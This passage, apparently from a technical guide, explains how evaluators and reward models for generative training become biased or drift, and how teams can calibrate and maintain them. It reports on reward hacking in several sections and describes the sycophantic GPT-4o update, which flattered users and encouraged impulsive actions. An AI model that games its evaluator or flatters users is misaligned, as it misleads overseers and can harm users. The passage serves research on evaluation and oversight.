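Whether an evaluator's bias does harm depends partly on the generator. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. Two generators made 16 versions of each missing part, and nine evaluators were used to choose the best and worst as training pairs. Training on pairs chosen by HPSv2 led to bright, detailed and vivid pictures, while training on PickScore's choices led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones.

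They also combined all nine evaluators by ranking the 16 versions with each and averaging the ranks. GPT-4 then scored the trained generators out of 100:

| Evaluator that chose the training pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| All nine, by average rank | 82.2 | 84.6 |

BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so PickScore suited it better. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, which benefited from HPSv2. In both cases the average rank did nearly as well as the better of the two, so it is a safe choice for a developer who doesn't know whether her generator tends to make vivid or plain pictures.

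Yuan and colleagues traced HPSv2's bias to its training data. In a sample of 1,000 human choices, GPT-4 scored the winning pictures 4.1 points higher for colour than the losing ones. In PickScore's data, the winners scored 0.2 points lower. This explains HPSv2's preference for vivid colours, but PickScore's difference is too small to explain a preference for muted ones. PickScore may only seem to favour muted pictures in comparison with HPSv2.

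Averaging evaluators cancels opposite biases but leaves shared ones in place. Yuan and colleagues found that generators trained on the average rank scored well with the public evaluators but less well with GPT-4, and took this as a sign of remaining reward hacking. Their calibrated version scores each picture by the share of rival versions it beats, averaged over the evaluators. The generator then learns to match the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected pictures instead of widening it without limit.

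After the researchers tuned the training settings, calibration raised FLUX.1 Fill's score from 87.6 to 88.5. Simply dropping the weakest evaluator raised it to 89.0, so the choice of evaluators may matter as much as the formula that combines them. Calibration also strengthened the evaluators' shared biases, which the researchers had to offset by giving more weight to two evaluators that measure how well a picture matches its text.

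### Measuring over-optimisation

These studies identify particular faults, but an older experiment measured how the damage grows with training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judges by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained a separate proxy evaluator on its labels, optimised text against the proxy and tracked the gold-standard score, which can fall if the optimisation goes too far. A LessWrong post on the work, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, reports that simple formulas describe the pattern surprisingly well. Because the gold standard was also a model, the experiment could measure the damage precisely but couldn't show what people would dislike about the results.

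Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model. A common protection against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the original model, as in Ziegler and colleagues' formula. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this penalty doesn't prevent over-optimisation when the evaluator's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme overestimates are not rare enough. A page with a greatly inflated score can then earn more reward than the penalty takes away.

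### Why variety shrinks with a good evaluator

Suppose that a generator answers the museum's request with a dark page 60% of the time and a walk-through gallery 40% of the time, and that the two are equally good. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the original model ρ. It is the average of the log ratio in Ziegler and colleagues' formula. Setting the derivative to zero, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

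log π(y) = log ρ(y) + r(y)/β + constant

or equivalently

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for page y. If both pages get the same reward, the exponential multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the split stays at 60% and 40%. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for any number of equally good outputs. The penalty can preserve the original proportions among them but can't make them more even.

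Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked what happens if judges slightly favour familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. They measure familiarity by the original model's log-probability and add it to the true quality:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log ρ(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the previous formula gives

π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(r_true(y)/β)

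Training therefore raises the original probabilities to a power above 1 whenever α is positive. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. The odds of the dark page over the gallery rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, so the generator makes the dark page about 88% of the time and the gallery 12%.

With these numbers, the bias behind this change raises the dark page's reward by only 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.16, so by the Bradley–Terry formula a judge would choose it 54% of the time. A single judge could cause the collapse, so it is a separate problem from the blandness that comes from pooling people with different tastes.

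Zhang and colleagues analyzed 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people tended to rate the more predictable one as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model measured predictability.

This is good evidence that people prefer predictable text, but it doesn't show how much variety that preference removes. The researchers measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. In a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is 0.0057 on the total, which would give a power of 1.06 if β is 0.1. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini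 had the same difficulty separating predictability from quality in stories.

Variety can also shrink without any bias towards familiar text. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a collapsed result often maximises the usual objective, especially when β is small. Suppose two pages start at 50% each, and an accurate evaluator scores one of them 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, the odds become e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, so training again makes the split 88% to 12%. Even if the evaluator is right that one page is slightly better, few museums would want the other to become so rare.

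### How narrow current models are

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, October 2026) reports the largest measurement for poetry, covering 1.1 million poems by 16 open models in 15 poetic forms and on 248 topics. The same 16 models and three larger ones wrote the 70,680 prompts, so that no single wording would shape the results.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral 3 model used it in 65%. About one in six Ministral poems opened with "in twilight's hush". Some repetition was specific to one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

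The models could use many more words than they commonly did. Even by a strict count, each rhymed at least 3,794 different words. But the most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the models' rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. For content words, the top 1% made up 46% to 62% of uses in the models' poems and 25% in the human ones.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The human collection contains only 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection usually contains more rare words, so 1% of its vocabulary is a longer list and covers a larger share of the text. A random sample of 1,442 poems from each model would allow a fairer comparison. Matthews and Hamilton also note that published poets are at the high end of human ability, so the results don't show how models compare with ordinary people.

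A high rate of repetition doesn't prove mode collapse either, because people repeat themselves too. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compare models with people on the same prompt. They use the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers are the same:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

The *collision ratio* is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. If human designers split 60% to 40% between two pages, their collision probability is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A generator that splits 88% to 12% has a collision probability of 0.79 and a ratio of 1.5. One that splits evenly has a ratio of 0.96, so it is slightly more varied than the designers.

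Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models on three large opinion surveys, using prompts that described a group of respondents. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. The researchers also compared programs written by models and by people, using structural similarity instead of exact matches. Two Gemma models were too uniform on this task and two Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Maximising variety would therefore have made the Qwen models' programs less like human ones.

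### Staying close to the original model

A stronger penalty for diverging from the original model limits reward hacking and mode collapse, but it also limits improvement. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output variety kept declining without the penalty. The penalty helped a capable original model keep some of its variety but lowered its accuracy on the training tasks, and it could keep a weak model from learning.

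*iADD* (2026) tested the same penalty on image generators. The penalty reduced reward hacking, but at equal reward it produced less varied images than a training method designed to balance reward and variety.

The two equally good museum pages show what the penalty can and can't do, compared with an alternative that changes the reward:

| Training | Dark page | Gallery |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60% | 40% |
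| Unbiased reward with penalty | 60% | 40% |
| α = 0.4, β = 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| α = 0.4, β = 0.4 | 69% | 31% |
| α = 0.4, β = 4 | 61% | 39% |
| Unbiased reward divided by probability | 50% | 50% |

Getting back to 61% requires a penalty 40 times as strong as the one that gave 88%, which would also prevent most real improvements. If the gallery really were better than the dark page by 0.2, its weight relative to the dark page would increase by only about 5% when β is 4, but by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.1.

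### Rewarding variety among good outputs

The last row of the table uses a method from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which argues that maximising the average reward pushes the model towards collapse and that the penalty only opposes this. The method therefore divides each output's reward by the output's current probability. If both pages have a reward of 1, the dark page's scaled reward is initially 1/0.6 = 1.7 and the gallery's is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so training favours the gallery until both pages are equally common. If the original rewards differ, the final probabilities are proportional to them.

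Almost every museum page or story a model generates is unique and has a very low probability, so dividing by it would make the reward erratic. A developer would first need to group similar outputs, and her choice of groups would determine what counts as variety. For example, ten dark pages with different fonts might count as ten kinds of page or as one.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that the target covers all the high-scoring kinds of output evenly. They report greater variety and better performance in language and chemistry models, with either direction of KL divergence as the penalty. Their result shows that variety and quality need not trade off when several good outputs exist.

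The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar methods for training on preferences. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when it selects training data, another method gives more weight to unusual answers, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. All of them need some test of quality, like the one in Damani and colleagues' story experiment, because a model can most easily produce unusual answers by writing nonsense.

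### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety from a finished model without any training. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. They argue that a collapsed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but the most typical answer to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list.

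They compared this with asking for one text at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. The automatic score in the table measures how much the texts differ in meaning, with a maximum of 100. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
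| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list gave almost all of the benefit for jokes, but for stories, people noticed a difference only when the model was also asked for probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models, and asking them to reason before listing the texts improved quality.

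Asking for probabilities seems to help less with questions that have a definite set of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers a model could list. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% with a plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A museum could therefore start by asking for several page designs, and ask for probabilities only if the designs are too similar.

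A varied list for one user doesn't prevent repetition across users, because the model has no record of what it has written for anyone else. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied 44,782 stories by 20 models and found that the models often named characters Elara or Elias. When the common names were banned, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half.

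Their alternative has the model write a story with placeholders and then suggest several sets of names with probabilities. A program counts the names used in earlier stories and favours sets whose names have appeared less often. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The placeholders and sets of names alone achieved an 89% reduction on average, and adding the running count raised this to 95%. Plots can still be repetitive when the names vary, but a developer could keep a similar count of anything a program can recognise, such as page layouts or opening phrases.

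### Changing the weights directly

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) increased variety by editing a model's weights without further training. They enlarged the weights that mattered more for instructions such as "Surprise me" than for ones such as "Be precise". They then asked six small models for unusual uses of everyday objects and for game-show challenges, and 720 people rated the answers.

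For the unusual uses, originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but people found the ideas less useful. Measures of mode collapse also improved. The added originality may be worth the lost usefulness when a designer wants ideas to choose from, but a museum that publishes the first page it gets would probably prefer usefulness.

### Fine-tuning on many human answers

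To match the range of what people make, a developer can train a model on examples of it. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on survey answers from real people. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on programs written by people also moved the ratio towards 1, whether the model was too uniform or too varied before.

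They also prove that the gap between the human and model collision probabilities can't exceed

√KL(p‖q)

where p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's. Variety must therefore approach the human level as the model gets closer to the human distribution. But small datasets can make matters worse. One model that had started near the human level reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey early in fine-tuning, before more data brought it back.

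A model can have the right amount of variety but the wrong mix of answers. If designers make the dark page 60% of the time and the gallery 40%, a model that makes them 40% and 60% of the time has the same collision probability. Creative requests also rarely have many human answers, since a museum usually commissions a single landing page. A developer could pay 50 designers to answer the same request or, for stories, use the many replies to each of Reddit's writing prompts. A model fine-tuned on the designers' pages would reproduce the weak ones as often as the designers made them, and reinforcement learning to remove those pages could narrow its output again.

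## Building, calibrating and maintaining the evaluator

Reinforcement learning can stop a generator from producing weak pages only if the evaluator recognises them. Developers have to build that evaluator, check it against people's judgments and keep it accurate as the generator changes. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of this work by Prithvi Rajasekaran. In his museum-page experiment, he used one Claude model's critiques to steer another's designs, without changing any weights. His evidence comes only from his own runs, but the problems he met would also affect an evaluator used in training.

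### Anthropic's design evaluator

Rajasekaran thought that a model couldn't consistently answer whether a page was beautiful, but that it could check the page against stated principles. He wrote four criteria:

| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a whole with its own mood | Higher |
| Originality | Deliberate choices instead of templates and default components | Higher |
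| Craft | Clear hierarchy of type, even spacing, harmonious colours, enough contrast | Lower |
| Functionality | Visitors can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks | Lower |

The originality criterion also marks down specific clichés, such as purple gradients over white cards. A list of clichés needs regular updates, because a generator that stops using one may start overusing another, as story models did when researchers banned their most common character names.

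Criteria alone don't establish what a 6 for originality looks like. Rajasekaran gave the evaluator example pages with detailed score breakdowns, which brought its judgments closer to his and reduced drift between rounds. His colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) write in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the team also used reference websites that matched its taste. They aim to reuse such examples across projects, since the same model tends to make the same mistakes, but fields other than web design would need their own examples.

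The evaluator could operate the live page, so it could find faults that don't show in a single screenshot, such as a menu that doesn't open. Operating the page also made each round slow. After each critique, the generator chose whether to refine its design or start again in a different style. Scores eventually levelled off below the maximum.

The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria pushed the pages towards one particular look, which Rajasekaran hadn't expected. The generator had received the criteria too, so the phrase was also a design instruction. Even the first page in a run, made before any critique, was better than one made without the criteria, so it's unclear how much the critiques contributed. A fairer test would give another generator the same criteria and number of attempts, but no critiques, and let people choose between the results without knowing which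 was which.

The pages also tended to become more complex with each round, which may be why Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. A developer can easily save every version and compare them at the end to pick the best.

Rajasekaran describes how he corrected the evaluator in a later project, in which a similar system built complete applications. At first, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested too superficially to find subtle bugs. He read its logs, looked for judgments that differed from his, changed its instructions and ran it again. After several rounds he found its grading reasonable, although it still missed small layout problems and bugs in parts of the application it hadn't explored.

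Logs are more useful than scores for finding out why the evaluator and the designer disagree. If the evaluator gives a cluttered museum page a 7 and the designer would give it a 4, the log may show that the evaluator never opened the crowded menu, or that it did and judged the menu acceptable. The first mistake requires more thorough testing, and the second requires a clearer criterion or another example.

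However, changing an evaluator's instructions can't make up for a sense it lacks. The system built a program for composing music in about four hours, for $124. The evaluator could operate the program but couldn't hear it, and Prabaker and Wilson report that people found the application well developed but the music poor.

A separate evaluator also isn't always worth its cost. Building a program that lets people make simple video games cost over 20 times as much with the full system as with a single model alone, although only the full system produced a working game. When a stronger Claude model arrived, Rajasekaran found that the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the generator could now do reliably, but still helped with harder ones.

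### Criteria that change during grading

Correcting an evaluator until it agrees with a developer works best if the developer's standard stays the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that developers' standards often change, and named this problem *criteria drift*.

Nine people with experience of building language-model products used a tool called EvalGen to create automatic checks for a simple task. GPT-3.5 had picked out and described up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. A language model in EvalGen could suggest criteria for the participants to edit. They then marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool picked the checks that best matched their marks.

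Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first rejected any answer containing something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

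People thus needed criteria to grade the outputs, but discovered those criteria only by grading, so a team can't finish its specification before seeing what the generator makes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs. But nobody used the tool for more than 40 minutes, so the study can't show whether criteria eventually settle. Criteria may well drift more in designing a museum page, which is much further from having a right answer than the study's task of picking names out of tweets.

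Graders' criteria drift partly because they learn and partly because their standards slip. Accepting answers with mostly proper nouns may be more sensible than the original rule, or the participants may just have become used to a mediocre model. A designer who has looked at 200 generated pages may start to accept layouts she would have rejected on the first day. To check whether her standards have slipped, she can apply the revised criterion to pages she graded earlier and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the generator's work to grade some of them too.

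Later tools let people see examples while they write criteria. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) observed eight practitioners as they set up a model to judge news headlines. One struggled because he had to define a good headline before seeing any. The researchers' tool, EvaluLLM, then has users pick the best headline without knowing which model wrote it, and reports how often the model judge agrees with them. Users also wanted to see results for each criterion, because they couldn't tell from an overall win rate what to fix.

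In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six people to review 50 exchanges with a hospital chatbot. The participants could easily spot poor replies but had trouble explaining what was wrong with them. In the resulting tool, users sort good and bad examples into groups, and a language model suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. The model can also split a vague criterion such as friendliness into smaller checks, for example whether the reply includes a greeting. A tool like this can help people state their preferences, but it can't resolve disagreements between them. One participant wanted the chatbot to skip the sympathetic small talk, while two others valued it as a sign of empathy.

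These three studies involved only 23 people, mostly software professionals. They provide good evidence that the problem is common but little evidence of how much the tools help. Shankar and colleagues did compare EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system, on product descriptions. Letting a person edit the criteria raised the share of bad descriptions caught from 49% to 73% and reduced the number of checks from nine to four. But both sets of checks rejected 39% of the good descriptions. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the descriptions themselves, so other users might benefit less.

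### When the outputs or the judge change

An evaluator can become less accurate even if the team's criteria stay the same. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) simulated this using human scores for bias, toxicity and personalisation in conversations between customers and online shops' chatbots. A model judge scored 500 chatbot turns in sequence. After the 214th turn, the mix of human scores changed abruptly, for example from mostly low to mostly high.

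At six points in the sequence, a program tried to improve the judge's instructions, using the human scores up to that point. One method had a stronger model write 12 new scoring rubrics, half from scratch and half as revisions. It then kept whichever rubric best matched a sample of human scores, including the current one. In one set of runs, its error compared with that of the original, never-updated instructions as follows:

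| Stage | Error compared with the original instructions |
|---|---|
| Shortly before the change | 58% lower |
| Immediately after the change | 12% higher |
| After the next update | 11% lower |
| After the final update | 25% lower |

The rubric had probably become too specialised to the earlier conversations. Every method in the experiment ended up better than the original instructions, but most didn't regain their full lead over them. Frequent checks helped. With the same rubric method, updating whenever the average error over the last 20 turns passed a threshold, rather than on a fixed schedule, cut the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale.

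Reinforcement learning similarly changes what the evaluator has to score, because the generator gradually stops making the kinds of pages the team used for calibration. This is also why RL-XAR needed new criteria after its first round of training. But Kleinkop and colleagues had an immediate human score for every turn, while a design team may get only a few dozen scores a week.

A company may also update the model behind its judging service without telling customers. If the average score of a museum's pages then falls, the pages may have become worse or the judge stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with *anchors*, a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. Because the anchors and their human scores stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the human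 ones.

Single gaps are noisy, so Li accumulates evidence as if betting on a change. For each rescored anchor, let y be the judge's score and h the human score, both from 0 to 1, and let

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

To test whether the judge has become more lenient, start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each anchor:

W = Πᵢ [1 + λᵢ(gᵢ − g₀)]

Here g₀ is the average gap when monitoring began, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Testing four criteria for both leniency and strictness makes eight tests, so the alarm threshold should be 8/0.05 = 160 to keep the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

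Suppose the judge's scores used to match the human scores, so that g₀ is 0.5, but are now all 0.1 higher. If λ is 2, every anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1, and the alarm sounds after 54 anchors. Real scores vary, so the alarm would usually take longer.

The usual alternative is to run a standard significance test at the 5% level after every new score. Li found that this raised a false alarm in 75% of sequences in which nothing had changed. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, and 27 independent tests would give a 75% chance of at least one. With the anchors, Li detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

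A team needs fresh human judgments of recent pages to detect when an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of output. Anchors can't show this because they predate that output.

### The GPT-4o update

Fresh human judgments can also mislead a team if they measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

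OpenAI trains its models on several rewards. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward takes 0.3 from a flattering answer and users' ratings add 0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery loses 0.22 overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it gains 0.02, so training starts to encourage it. (These numbers are hypothetical, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

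OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, meaning excessive eagerness to please. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people who tried this version were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

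The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked the answers. If people enjoy flattery, flattering answers score higher in both training and the trial. More flattering answers won slightly more often in Prolific's votes, which suggests that people do enjoy it.

Comparing the update with its predecessor also couldn't reveal a fault that the two shared. OpenAI went back to the March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version.

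Testers' instincts shouldn't always overrule user data. Companies have little reason to publish cases in which testers were uneasy but the release went well, so outsiders don't know how often such instincts are right. Some people also loved GPT-4o, and Schechner (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, describes a user who cried on learning that OpenAI planned to retire it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But offering a choice of personalities doesn't solve the whole problem, because encouraging someone's impulsive decisions can harm them even if they enjoy the conversation.

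OpenAI has since said that it will let qualitative concerns block a release and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. According to company figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies by more than two thirds.

A team can also test whether its unease is justified. The testers could have collected the answers that bothered them and written 50 prompts likely to produce more like them. Judges who didn't know which model had written each answer could then have looked specifically for flattery.

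### Measurability and the cost of expert judgment

User ratings are attractive partly because they are plentiful and cost little to collect. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argues that measurement largely determines what AI learns. His law states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is most verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when a check is quick and accurate, works on many solutions at once, and can rank them by quality.

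Wei points out that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, but also that a benchmark rarely becomes popular unless it's easy to check. Popular benchmarks therefore can't show how much more slowly AI improves at tasks that are hard to check.

Generating museum pages with a model as judge meets some of Wei's conditions, since the judge can quickly rank thousands of pages. But people don't agree on what makes a page good, and the judge's accuracy has to be tested. Training can still work, as the 69-point gain among Arena's voters showed, but it then improves the generator by those voters' standard. The GPT-4o update is a less welcome example of Wei's argument, because OpenAI could easily measure whether users liked an answer, and the model became better at producing answers they liked.

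Wei adds that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key, can make a task more verifiable. For creative work, experts can judge a sample to calibrate a model judge. The 140,000 comparisons in Pref-GRPO would take people 700 hours. A strong model could make them for about $220 at Li's price of $0.00156 for judging a short text. Five designers could judge 200 pairs each in about five hours of combined work. Experts can therefore calibrate the judge even when supplying the reward directly would take them far too long.

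The saving is smaller for long works and for judgments with written reasons. It is also temporary, because the designers' judgments become less useful as the generator produces new kinds of page and as the designers' criteria change. The team therefore has to keep paying for new judgments, which it wouldn't need to do in mathematics, where an answer key stays correct.

### A maintenance procedure

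A team should begin by looking at real outputs and collecting human judgments of them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from actual failures. It also advises choosing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. That advice works for questions such as whether the museum's opening hours are correct, but for visual appeal it would remove legitimate differences of taste, so the team should keep every judge's answer in that case.

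Some of the judged examples can go into the evaluator's instructions. The team must keep the rest out of tuning, because testing the evaluator on examples it has already seen doesn't show how well it judges new ones. Fifty pairs are enough to find obvious problems but not to measure agreement precisely. If the evaluator matches people on 70% of 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 points for 200 pairs.

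The team should then measure agreement separately for each criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that no model it tested was acceptably consistent on every criterion, so a good average can hide a criterion on which the judge is unreliable. Anthropic recommends using a separate model judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

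As with preference models, the right target for each criterion is how often people agree with each other. Agreement between model judges is no substitute, because the judges can share a preference, such as favoring fluency over accuracy (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

Next, someone should try to fool the evaluator. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simple test that reverses the meaning of a criterion and leaves the answer unchanged. A judge that applies the criterion should reverse its verdict. On a set of health conversations, the judge did so for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, but that is unlikely to explain such low rates.

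The team could submit a stock template, as well as checking which edits to a museum page change its score. It should also submit unusual pages that designers admire, such as the walk-through gallery, to see whether the evaluator rejects good work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on the research benchmark CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after people corrected faults in the grading and tasks and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

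The judge that tests the finished generator should be different from the one that rewarded it during training. A model from another family is less likely to share the training judge's biases, but people should do the final test. If the reward came from visitors' clicks, designers or visitors who have used the site for a month would be a better check than more clicks.

After each round of training, the team repeats these checks on new outputs and rescores the anchors. It should read the highest-scoring outputs, where the model is most likely to be exploiting the evaluator, and those on which the training and testing judges disagree most. If a criterion changes, the team records the new version and regrades the old examples with it. Someone has to be responsible for this work; at Anthropic, dedicated teams maintain the shared testing software, while product teams and experts in each field write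 most of the tests.

Training should stop when people no longer prefer the new outputs in blind comparisons, even if the reward is still rising. Raters should compare each new version with the best one so far and with a fixed older version, which helps to reveal a slow decline. A small test can miss real progress. If people truly prefer the new version 55% of the time, 100 comparisons will show a statistically significant lead only about 13% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 780. A team that can't run that many should keep the version people liked best and train further only if a gain too small to detect would be worth the cost.
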